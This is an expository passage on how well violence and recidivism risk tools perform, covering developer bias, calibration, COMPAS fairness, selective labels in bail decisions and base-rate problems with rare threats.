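Even agreement between raters seems to be lower outside research projects. Researchers using the same extremism tool usually gave similar ratings, with agreement between 0.76 and 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the two studies of practitioners found values from 0.47 to 0.80. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not justify recommending any of these tools over another, but that the tools are useful as checklists of things to look into. Nobody yet knows whether the tools beat an experienced officer's unaided judgement at predicting who will attack.

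### When developers test their own tools

People who design a tool often publish studies of how well it works. They may also sell manuals, run training courses or testify as expert witnesses, and they gain professionally if it does well. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared designers' studies with independent ones for nine widely used tools, using 104 samples with 30,165 participants.

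They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the tool flagged a person who did harm, divided by the odds that it flagged a person who did not. In the earlier invented table of 100 men, the tool flagged 21 of the 35 who assaulted again and missed 14, for odds of 1.5. It flagged 13 of the 65 who did not and did not flag the other 52, for odds of 0.25. The ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.25, or 6. A tool that did no better than chance would have a ratio of 1.

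The average ratio was 6.22 in studies that a tool's designer wrote or co-wrote and 3.08 in independent studies. For the 100 men, a ratio of about 3 could mean that the tool still flags 21 of those who will assault again but wrongly flags 22 of the others instead of 13. An officer acting on a flag would then be wrong about half the time.

The gap could have causes other than dishonesty. Designers may train their raters better, follow their own manual more closely, or test the tool on people like those they built it for. They may also leave disappointing results unpublished. Singh and colleagues found the gap in journal articles but not in theses and government reports. This would fit the last explanation, but very few of the designers' studies were theses or government reports.

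The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. The main analysis also grouped people rated moderate risk with those rated high risk. When the team grouped them with the low-risk people instead, they found no clear difference between designers' studies and independent ones. But Burghart reports the same effect for police tools, in a later and mostly separate set of studies. An agency choosing a tool would be wise to ignore the developer's figure and look for an independent test on people like those it deals with.

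Readers often could not easily spot the problem. In 25 of the studies that Singh and colleagues collected, a designer or translator of the tool was among the authors, and none of the 25 disclosed this. The two comparisons between tools and unstructured judgement share a lead author, who also helped develop a tool for adolescents. She and her colleagues disclosed this in their 2021 review and noted that none of the studies in it had used the tool.

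### Adding up or judging at the end

Structured professional judgement leaves the final rating to the assessor. Whether this costs accuracy is still in dispute, and the reviews disagree.

In the independent studies that Singh and colleagues collected, structured professional judgement tools did significantly better than actuarial ones, with an odds ratio of 5.07 against 2.56. Burghart found the opposite among police tools. For sexual offenders, *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism in Online Versus Contact Child Sexual Offending* describes a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which actuarial tools were the most accurate, followed by structured professional judgement and then unstructured judgement. Among patients leaving secure hospitals, the HCR-20 and the VRAG tied at 0.69. Fazel's 2012 meta-analysis also found no significant difference between structured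 professional judgement and actuarial tools.

These results need not contradict each other, because nearly all of them compare one tool on one group of people with a different tool on another group. A well-made checklist for psychiatric patients may easily predict violence better than a crude formula for burglars, whether or not judgement helps. And since researchers often just add up the items of a structured professional judgement tool, a good result for the HCR-20 may show only that its items are well chosen.

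A fairer test would have the same assessors rate the same people and report both the sum of the items and the final judgement. If the final judgement predicted violence better than the sum, the assessors' judgement would be improving the prediction. The psychologist Laura Guy came closest to this in 2008 with a survey of 113 studies. Palo Alto University reports that the final ratings predicted about as well as actuarial tools did. On that evidence, a trained assessor who has worked through a good checklist loses little or no accuracy by making a final judgement, though the evidence that she gains any is weak.

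The choice may then depend on what else the assessment is for. A hospital team planning a patient's release has to know what might make him violent and what to do about it, and the team must write this down when using a structured professional judgement tool. An officer at the end of a domestic call has a few minutes to make a yes-or-no decision about a warrant, so a thirteen-item form is more suitable.

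### Lay people against a commercial tool

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a result that seemed to undermine the case for risk scores in court. They recruited lay people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and they were right about 62 percent of the time on average. COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use, was right about 65 percent of the time on the same defendants. The majority view of 20 participants on each defendant was right 67 percent of the time.

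Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. This agrees with the older finding that crude formulas predict nearly as well as elaborate ones. It also suggests that the lay people did well because the few facts that matter were easy to find in a description a few lines long.

The participants also had the advantage of learning after every prediction whether they had been right. Zhiyuan Lin and three colleagues suspected that this mattered, because clinicians and judges seldom find out so quickly, if at all. When they repeated the experiment under similar conditions in 2020, they got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid. But the tools predicted significantly better than participants who received no feedback. The tools also did better than people when both had more facts about each defendant.

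Feedback can make people more accurate by showing them how common reoffending is, even if they get no better at telling defendants apart. Suppose 10 defendants in 100 will commit a violent crime. A participant who doesn't know this flags 40 of them, including 7 of the 10, and is right about 64 of the 100. After a few dozen corrections, she realises that violence is rarer than she thought and flags only 16, including 4 of the 10. She is now right about 82, though she ranks the defendants no better than before. Someone who never learns the outcomes can't make this adjustment, while a formula already reflects the base rate in the data its developers used.

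Viljoen and colleagues cite the lack of realistic feedback as a reason to doubt that we can learn much about practice from the Florida experiment. A judge also has information that an online participant lacks, since she sees the defendant and hears his lawyer. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, researchers therefore choose between an experiment, which gives people and tools the same task but leaves out much of what a judge knows, and a study of real decisions, which keeps that information but makes the outcomes hard to compare.

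### The outcomes nobody sees

Real decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody learns what the detained defendants would have done if released. This problem, called selective labels, can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and 30 of them would commit a violent crime if released. The judge learns that 40 of them have been threatening witnesses, which the records don't show, and she jails those 40. Of the 60 she releases, 6 commit a violent crime. The other 24 who would have committed one are in jail.

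A researcher who has only the records sees that 6 of the 60 released men were violent, a rate of 10 percent. Since all the records look alike, he assumes that the 40 jailed men would have behaved the same way. He calculates that 4 of them would have been violent and concludes that the judge locked up 36 harmless people. In fact, 24 of the jailed men would have been violent. Any formula he builds from these files will give men with this record a 10 percent risk, when the true figure is 30 percent, and will make the judge seem far too strict.

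If the judge had instead jailed the 40 men who looked sullen, and sullenness was unrelated to violence, about 12 of them and 18 of the released men would have been violent. The researcher's assumption would then have been correct. He can't tell from this judge's files which of the two situations he is in, because they contain no outcomes for the men she jailed. The problem also affects ordinary accuracy figures, because an AUC from released patients or defendants measures how well a tool ranks people already judged safe enough to release.

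### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues found a way around part of the problem. They had records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so their algorithm predicted that outcome. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the algorithm builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones.

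Their solution relies on some judges releasing more people than others, and on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so that a lenient judge and a strict judge in the same court face similar defendants. The researcher knows what happened to the people the lenient judge released, including many whom the strict judge would have jailed.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear in court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 15 fail to appear. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 and counts the 10 with the highest algorithmic scores as jailed. Because all 90 were actually released, he knows who failed to appear and doesn't have to guess. If 6 of those 10 failed to appear, then 12 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 15 of the 80 released by the strict judge.

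When Kleinberg and his colleagues did this with the New York data, the algorithm's selections were better than those of the strict judges. Strict judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, including many whom the algorithm rated as low risk, rather than just the next most risky defendants. Judges also released nearly half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear.

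The team also simulated a policy in which the algorithm made every decision. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear fell by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Every type of crime, including violent crime, also fell in the simulation, although the algorithm ranked defendants only by their risk of missing court.

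These figures are less secure than the comparison of lenient and strict judges. The algorithm would release some defendants whom the real judges jailed, so the team had to estimate their outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. This assumes that jailed and released defendants with similar records are equally risky, which is the assumption that misled the researcher in the example. The team tested it and found that the algorithm kept an advantage even if the jailed defendants were considerably riskier than released defendants with similar records. The comparison between judges is also open to doubt, because it assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using private information.

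Kleinberg and his colleagues also built a model of the judges' decisions and used it to choose whom to release. It did better than the judges, just as Lewis Goldberg's models of clinicians had outperformed the clinicians in 1970. Inconsistency apparently hurt the judges' decisions more than seeing the defendant in person helped them.

All of this is simulation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that where courts have actually given judges risk scores, decisions have changed modestly at most.

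### What holds with weaker assumptions

The judges' decisions may differ from the algorithm's for reasons other than poor prediction. A judge might think jailing an innocent person is much worse than a missed court date, or know things about defendants that justify her choices. In 2024 the economist Ashesh Rambachan published a test that allows for both. He concludes that a judge is predicting badly only if no combination of private information and a consistent weighting of the two errors could explain her decisions.

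In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge sees 100 young defendants and releases 90, of whom 9 fail to appear. Even if all 10 he jailed would also have failed to appear, the total would be 19. A second judge sees a similar 100 young defendants and releases 60, of whom 5 fail to appear. So at most 14 of the 40 she jailed, or 35 percent, would have failed to appear. She also releases a group of older defendants with long records of missing court, and half of them fail to appear.

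If she were predicting accurately, there would be some level of risk above which she jails people. The older men she released had an average risk of 50 percent, so that level must be at least 50 percent. The young men she jailed had an average risk of at most 35 percent, so it can't be higher than 35 percent. No level satisfies both conditions, however much she dislikes jailing people and whatever she noticed in the courtroom. This argument assumes that she applies the same standard to both groups. If she thinks young defendants deserve jail more than older ones with the same risk, her decisions could be consistent with accurate predictions.

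Rambachan applied the test to bail decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct before trial. The true share could be higher, because a judge can predict badly without making decisions that contradict each other so plainly. His finding is narrower than the gains Kleinberg and his colleagues simulated. He found that letting an algorithm decide would improve on the judges' decisions in the cases where he could show these mistakes. In the remaining cases, the judges may have known something that the algorithm did not.

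## What does a score of 20 percent say about one person?

Studies that compare tools with people mostly measure how well each ranks cases. An officer acting on a single case also needs the probability attached to the score to be accurate. New Jersey's directive, for example, treated an ODARA score of 5 as a 53 percent likelihood of another assault. That figure is accurate only if about 53 of every 100 men with that score assault a partner again.

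This property is calibration. A tool is calibrated if, for every probability *s* that it gives,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*

Here *S* is the stated probability, and *Y* is 1 if the person does harm and 0 if not. So of all the people the tool scores at 20 percent, 20 percent do harm.

A tool can rank people well and still fail this test. In an invented example, two tools sort 300 men into the same three groups.

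| Group of 100 men | Tool A gives | Tool B gives | Men who do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 10% | 10 |
| Middle | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 40 |

The tools have the same AUC because they put the men in the same order. But Tool B is calibrated, while Tool A gives half the true risk. Suppose the police visit every man with a stated risk of at least 15 percent. With Tool A they visit 100 men, including 40 of the 70 who will do harm, and with Tool B they visit 200, including 60 of the 70. Whether a man in the middle group gets a visit therefore depends on which tool the police use. Police who use Tool A also apply a stricter threshold than they intended, since a stated risk of 15 percent is a true risk of 30 percent.

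### Grading probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0. For a man with a stated risk of 20 percent, the squared difference is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if he does harm and 0.2², or 0.04, if he does not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

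Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed rate in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed rate and the base rate, so it is large when the tool separates dangerous people from safe ones. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it does not depend on the tool.

In the example, the base rate is 70 in 300, or 23 percent, so uncertainty is 0.179. Both tools have a resolution of 0.016. Tool B has no calibration error, so its Brier score is 0.163, while Tool A's calibration error of 0.018 raises its score to 0.181. Someone who gave every man a risk of 23 percent would score 0.179, slightly better than Tool A, without distinguishing between the men at all.

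A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed rate up the side. If the tool is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The tool overstates risk for groups below the diagonal and understates it for groups above. If the points form a flat line, the tool is not separating people by risk at all.

*Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) provides real data for such a diagram. The VRAG sorts offenders into nine categories. Its developers published a rate of violent reoffending for each, based on 618 men from a secure psychiatric hospital in Ontario. Rossegger and her colleagues scored 206 men before their discharge in the Swiss canton of Zurich and followed them for seven years. The table shows the six highest categories.

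| VRAG category | Published rate | Rate in Zurich | Men in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 10% | 41 |
| 5 | 35% | 15% | 41 |
| 6 | 44% | 19% | 43 |
| 7 | 55% | 32% | 34 |
| 8 | 76% | 50% | 8 |
| 9 | 100% | 43% | 7 |

All six points would lie below the diagonal. They mostly rise from left to right, so the tool ranked the men fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72. But its published rates imply about 75 violent reoffenders among the 206 men, when there were actually 37. The rates for the top two categories are uncertain in both countries, since the published rate of 100 percent came from only nine men.

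Rossegger and colleagues describe the VRAG's Brier score of 0.18 as good overall performance. That seems too generous, because predicting the Zurich base rate of 18 percent for every man would have scored a better 0.15. Nobody knew that base rate in advance, but an agency with a few years of its own records could have estimated it.

### Why calibration fails in a new place or time

A tool's percentages reflect how common the outcome was in the group its developers studied. The Zurich team closely matched the original Ontario study, using trained raters who worked from files to score adult men who had committed similar crimes. Yet 31 percent of the Ontario men reoffended violently, against 18 percent in Zurich. Part of the gap may come from record-keeping. Both studies counted criminal charges as well as convictions, but a Swiss criminal record shows a charge only while the investigation is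 open, so the Zurich team could have missed charges that did not lead to a conviction.

The same problem appeared outside Zurich. In eight earlier studies that Rossegger and her colleagues collected, the rate of violent reoffending among men in category 7 ranged from 29 to 80 percent. Those studies followed people for different periods and counted different things as reoffending, as do the agencies that use the tool.

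Developers can often correct the percentages without rebuilding the tool. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) tested OxRec, a tool built on Swedish prisoners, on 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons. In Sweden 21 percent had reoffended violently within two years, but in the Netherlands only 16 percent did, and the tool predicted far too many offences. The researchers lowered the baseline risk in the formula and shrank the effect of all the risk factors by the same proportion, after which the predicted and observed numbers matched. Since the factors kept their relative weights, the prisoners' ranking by risk did not change, and the AUC stayed at a moderate 0.68.

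A version of OxRec corrected for the Netherlands would have badly understated the risk in a group released from prison in England. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tested OxRec on 1,770 people, of whom 43 percent reoffended within two years.

Calibration can also fail over time. If violence becomes less common in a city, a tool that was right ten years ago will now overstate risk. A person's risk changes too, because each month without an offence is evidence that he is safer than he seemed on release. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* reports that models which ignore this offence-free time become seriously inaccurate unless recalibrated.

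But not every tool loses accuracy quickly. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* describes a test of FoVOx, a tool for forensic psychiatric patients, on a later group than the one its developers used. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme, was 0.95 for predictions over two years and 0.83 over one year.

### When arrests stand in for offences

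A tool can predict arrests accurately and still misstate the risk of assault. Suppose 20 percent of the men in each of two districts commit another assault, and the police arrest half of those in the first district and a quarter of those in the second. A tool trained on arrests will give the men a score of 10 percent in the first district and 5 percent in the second. The tool will look calibrated in any check against arrest records, although it understates the risk in both districts and makes the first look twice as dangerous as the second.

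Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, make this objection to the data behind COMPAS, pointing out that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes. The problem is probably smaller for homicide, which the police usually learn about, than for drug offences or partner violence. A developer can reduce it by predicting an outcome that depends less on police discretion, or by asking victims, but neither recovers every unreported offence.

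### How rarely anyone checks

Despite all these ways for calibration to fail, researchers seldom test it. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found 36 validation studies with nearly 600,000 participants. Only two reported calibration, both for the Static-99. Both gave the ratio of predicted to observed reoffenders, which should be 1. In the larger study it was 1.90, so the tool predicted almost twice as many reoffenders as there were. In the other it was 1.30, with a margin of error that included 1.

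Even a ratio of 1 would be weak evidence, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A tool that gave everyone the base rate would also have a ratio of 1.

The record is little better for the revised VRAG. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) found that two of its 15 studies reported testing calibration. Both used the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which sorts people into groups by predicted risk and compares the expected and observed numbers of offenders in each group. An agency that buys a tool today will therefore usually have evidence that the tool ranks people better than chance, but no independent evidence that its percentages are right.

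### Can a rate from a group apply to one man?

Suppose a well-calibrated tool puts a man's risk at 35 percent. Some psychologists have argued that the figure is still useless, because it describes a group and the court has to decide about one man.

Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke made the best-known version of this argument in 2007, using the VRAG. In its fifth category, 41 of 116 men had reoffended, or 35 percent. They calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the group's rate with a standard formula devised by the statistician Edwin Wilson:

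[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96. With *r* at 0.35 and *n* at 116, the interval runs from 27 to 44 percent. To get a margin of error for one man, they kept *r* the same and set *n* to 1. The interval then ran from 3 to 91 percent, and they concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

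The statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015) reject this calculation in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. The formula requires an observed rate among *n* people, and in a sample of one person that rate can only be 0 or 100 percent, so it can't be 35 percent. The formula also estimates the rate in the group, whatever the value of *n*. A smaller *n* only shows how uncertain that estimate would be if researchers had studied fewer men.

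Their deeper objection is that these data contain no information about how risk varies between men in the same category. If 60 percent of the men in a category reoffend, perhaps every man had a 60 percent risk and chance determined who reoffended. Or perhaps 60 percent of them were certain to reoffend and the others were certain not to. In either case, if a researcher picks two of the men at random, there is a 36 percent chance that both reoffend, a 48 percent chance that exactly one does, and a 16 percent chance that neither does. A larger sample would not help, because each man still supplies only one outcome. Doctors can estimate one patient's own risk of a migraine by counting her attacks over many months, but researchers cannot release the same man many times and count his assaults.

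These data therefore cannot provide an interval of any width around the man's personal risk. Imrey and Dawid distinguish this *individual* risk from the *individualised* risk that a tool provides, which is the rate among people who share his recorded characteristics. A clinician who names a percentage after interviewing him cannot supply a margin of error for his individual risk either.

Karl Hanson, who helped develop the Static-99, and Philip Howard argued in 2010 that individual confidence intervals do not show decision-makers how accurate an assessment is. A man either reoffends or does not, so an interval meant to contain his outcome 95 percent of the time must include both possibilities unless his risk is below 5 percent or above 95 percent. This would be true even if the tool had his risk exactly right.

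Part of the 2007 critique still holds. Hart and his colleagues also said that the intervals for neighbouring VRAG categories overlapped so much that the data supported only three levels of risk instead of nine. Imrey and Dawid narrowed the intervals by fitting a trend across all the categories, and by the same standard found five levels. More data would separate the categories further. Such overlap is a good reason to distrust a tool built on a few dozen people, but not to distrust group rates in general.

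When clinicians objected that they were treating one patient, not a group, Meehl asked them to imagine having to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver with one loaded chamber and another with five. Nobody would call the odds irrelevant, even though the player fires only once. Similarly, police who believed there was a 50 percent chance of an attempted murder next week would surely protect the target, even if they could not say whether the attempt would happen.

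### Which group does he belong to?

The roulette player knows how many chambers there are, but a man under assessment belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. For the man with the knife in the New Jersey example, the rate is 3 in 1,000 a year among men in general, 35 percent over two years among the New York men with a police record, and 53 percent over about five years among men with his ODARA score. All these figures could be correct and could describe him. Philosophers call the choice between them the reference class problem.

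Different scores for the same man can all be calibrated, so calibration alone does not determine which one to use. Suppose a tool divides the New York men into two halves, with rates of 20 and 50 percent. The tool is calibrated, but so is a rule that gives every man 35 percent. The tool is more useful because it has better resolution, meaning that it separates men at lower risk from men at higher risk. This suggests using the rate for the narrowest group whose members resemble the man in ways that affect his risk.

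But narrow groups are small. There may be thousands of men with a record of partner violence, a few hundred who also own a gun, and four who also lost a job last month and have talked of suicide. If one of the four attacked his partner, the observed rate is 25 percent, but the true rate could easily be 5 or 60 percent. Statistical models deal with this by assuming that each fact changes the risk in roughly the same way for everyone, so researchers can estimate the effect of owning a gun from one set of men and the effect of losing a job from another. The accuracy of the estimate for the man therefore depends on how well that assumption holds.

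Two well-made tools can give the same man different risks because they use different facts about him. As Imrey and Dawid note, there may be no objective reason to prefer either one. A court that sees only one of the numbers may not realise that it depended on which tool was chosen.

### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

The choice of group is most contentious when the groups are racial. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not reoffend. Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely to have a low-risk rating as white defendants who did.

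Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both races. The criminologist Anthony Flores and his colleagues found that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Researchers call this calibration too, but it is a weaker property than the one defined above, because a COMPAS score from 1 to 10 can mean the same thing for both groups without being a probability.

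Both sides had their facts right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why, using the same Florida data for 6,150 defendants. She starts from an identity that holds for any tool and any threshold:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless people whom the tool flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who do harm whom the tool fails to flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do harm, and *p* is the base rate.

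The identity follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* do harm, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of harmless people flagged. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* harmless people in the group gives the false positive rate.

Suppose two groups differ only in their base rates of harm. In each group, 60 percent of the people the tool flags go on to do harm, and the tool misses 40 percent of those who do harm.

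| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Do harm | 50 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 12 |
| Flags that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Harmless people flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

A harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second. If the tool instead flagged 17 percent of harmless people and missed 40 percent of the others in both groups, a flag would be right 78 percent of the time in the first group and 60 percent in the second. When base rates differ, a tool that makes mistakes cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across the two groups.

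In the Florida data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If predictive values and false negative rates had been equal for the two groups, that difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The real gap was larger because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for black defendants. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted at higher thresholds for high risk than the one ProPublica used, which some critics had called too low.

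Which kind of equality matters more depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged, and mathematics cannot settle it. If judges jail people with high scores, a higher false positive rate for one group means that more of its harmless members go to jail. If a high score brings drug treatment or help finding work, the same imbalance may benefit that group. But a judge has good reason to want a score of 7 to mean the same thing for every defendant, since otherwise she would have to adjust it for race herself.

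The base rates can also be challenged, because they count arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing, and scores that predict arrest equally well for both races would overstate how much crime black defendants commit. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue on these grounds that making COMPAS fairer need not make it worse at predicting actual crime. They also conclude from a causal analysis that race itself raises the scores. Risk tools do not use race as an input, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, so any such effect would have to work through facts such as age and earlier arrests. The identity holds whatever the true base rates are. If they are closer together than the arrest rates, the conflict between the two kinds of fairness is milder, but nobody has the data to tell how much.

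### How well people state probabilities

People can be calibrated too, if they put numbers on their predictions. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes published an unusually large test of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. They compared the probability analysts had given each event with what happened. Both discrimination and calibration were very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

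The analysts' main error was underconfidence. They gave probabilities closer to 50 percent than their knowledge justified, like a forecaster who says 75 percent for events that happen 90 percent of the time. On a reliability diagram, their points would form a line steeper than the diagonal, whereas the VRAG's line in Zurich was shallower. Underconfidence was worse for difficult forecasts and for those that mattered most to policy, perhaps because analysts expect more blame for a confident mistake than for a cautious one. Mandel and Barnes could remove much of the error by adjusting the numbers afterwards, as Fazel's team adjusted OxRec.

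This result does not carry over easily to police officers or psychiatrists. Many strategic forecasts concern events that become public within months, so analysts can find out whether they were right. More importantly, people who assess the risk of violence often give no numerical probability. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that in structured professional judgement the evaluator decides what "high", "medium" and "low" mean, and that calibration is generally available only for actuarial tools. If a psychiatrist calls 50 patients high risk and 15 of them become violent, nobody can tell whether she was well calibrated, because she never said how many she expected.

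Tools that give numbers use the same words for very different probabilities. The Dutch version of OxRec classes a person as high risk if he has a 30 percent chance of violent reoffending within two years. In the Ontario sample, the rates of violent reoffending in the VRAG's top two categories were 76 and 100 percent. A judge who reads only "high risk" in a report cannot tell which probability the writer meant.

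Professionals disagree about what such words mean even when they work together. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote in an estimate that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. In 2008 Zoe Hilton, one of ODARA's developers, and her colleagues asked 60 forensic clinicians to make decisions about offenders with different probabilities of violence. Adding labels such as "high risk" to the numbers did not improve the decisions, and the clinicians disagreed widely about what the labels meant.

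Numbers remove that ambiguity, but people still react to how they are worded. In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from hospital. When told that patients like him had a 20 percent chance of committing a violent act, 21 percent refused to discharge him. When told that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit one, 41 percent refused. The second wording probably led them to picture the 20 violent patients.

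## Why do accurate tools fail on rare threats?

Partner violence is fairly common, at least among men who already have a police record for it. Attacks on schools and public figures are thousands of times rarer, so even a tool far more accurate than any used to predict partner violence would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged.

Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. One of their examples was a questionnaire meant to identify army recruits who would cope badly with basic training. It flagged 55 percent of the men who did cope badly, but also 19 percent of the men who did well. If 5 percent of recruits cope badly, then among 10,000 recruits the test correctly flags 275 and wrongly flags 1,805, so only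 13 percent of its flags are right. The army would make the right decision for about 80 percent of recruits if it rejected every flagged man, but for about 95 percent if it ignored the questionnaire and accepted everyone.

### Ten attackers in a million

The problem gets much worse as the outcome gets rarer. In a city of a million people, 10 of whom will attack someone in the coming year, a police tool with a sensitivity of 90 percent would flag 9 of the 10. The table shows how many other people it would flag.

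| Whom the police assess | Specificity | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 people | 99% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| All 1,000,000 people | 99.9% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 people whom someone has reported, including all 10 attackers | 99% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

With a specificity of 99 percent, the tool wrongly flags only 1 in 100 harmless people, but there are almost a million harmless people. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000, there would still be more than 100 false alarms for every attacker it correctly flagged. For half the flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only 9 people in the whole city, which is a specificity of about 99.999 percent.

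The same calculation is easier to do with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity/(1 − specificity)

The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag an attacker than someone else. Here it is 0.90/0.01, or 90. The odds that a random resident is an attacker are about 1 to 100,000, and a flag raises them to about 1 to 1,100. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even a tool that flagged all 10 attackers would have a ratio of only 100.

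Real tools have much lower ratios. ODARA's original AUC implies that if it flags half of the men who will assault again, it also flags 15 percent of the others, a ratio of only about 3.

### Why teams start from reports

The table's first and last rows are for the same tool, but in the last row the police assess only people whom a classmate, relative or colleague has reported for something they said or did. Before the tool is used, reporting raises the share of attackers among the people assessed from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. This thousandfold increase is much larger than any increase the tool adds.

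The row is optimistic, though. If nobody reports four of the attackers, no tool can find them among the reports. The tool's specificity would probably also fall, because harmless people who get reported have often made threats or shown an interest in weapons, so they look more like attackers than a random resident does. If the tool wrongly flags 10 percent of them instead of 1 percent, it raises 99 false alarms, and about 8 percent of its flags are correct. That is still about 90 times the share that are correct when the tool screens the whole city and wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless people.

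American agencies reached the same conclusion from studying school attacks. In a 2000 FBI report based on 18 school shootings and foiled plots, the FBI profiler Mary Ellen O'Toole warned that public checklists of warning signs would wrongly label many non-violent students as dangerous. She proposed that schools assess a student only after he had made a threat. Two years later the Secret Service and the Department of Education published a study of 41 attackers in 37 incidents between 1974 and 2000, and reported that they had found no useful profile. Nearly two-thirds of the attackers had rarely or never been in trouble at school. About seven in ten had felt bullied or persecuted, but so have many students who never attack anyone.

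The attackers' behavior beforehand was more revealing. Almost all of them had done something that worried somebody. In 81 percent of the incidents, at least one other person, usually a friend or classmate, had known that the attacker was considering or planning an attack.

These figures cover only attackers, so they do not show how often harmless students say similar things as a joke or in anger. Harmless students may make vague threats quite often. Choosing a date and trying to get a gun is much more unusual, and conduct like this probably has a far higher likelihood ratio than being bullied or doing badly at school.

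### How likely is likely enough?

Counting correct decisions gives a missed attacker and a needless police visit equal weight, though few people would consider them equally bad. A threshold for acting has to account for the harm each kind of error causes.

Let *p* be the probability that a person will attack if nobody intervenes. *B* is the benefit of intervening when it is needed, and *C* is the cost of intervening when it isn't. The expected gain from intervening is

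*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is above zero when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging gives the rule: intervene when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

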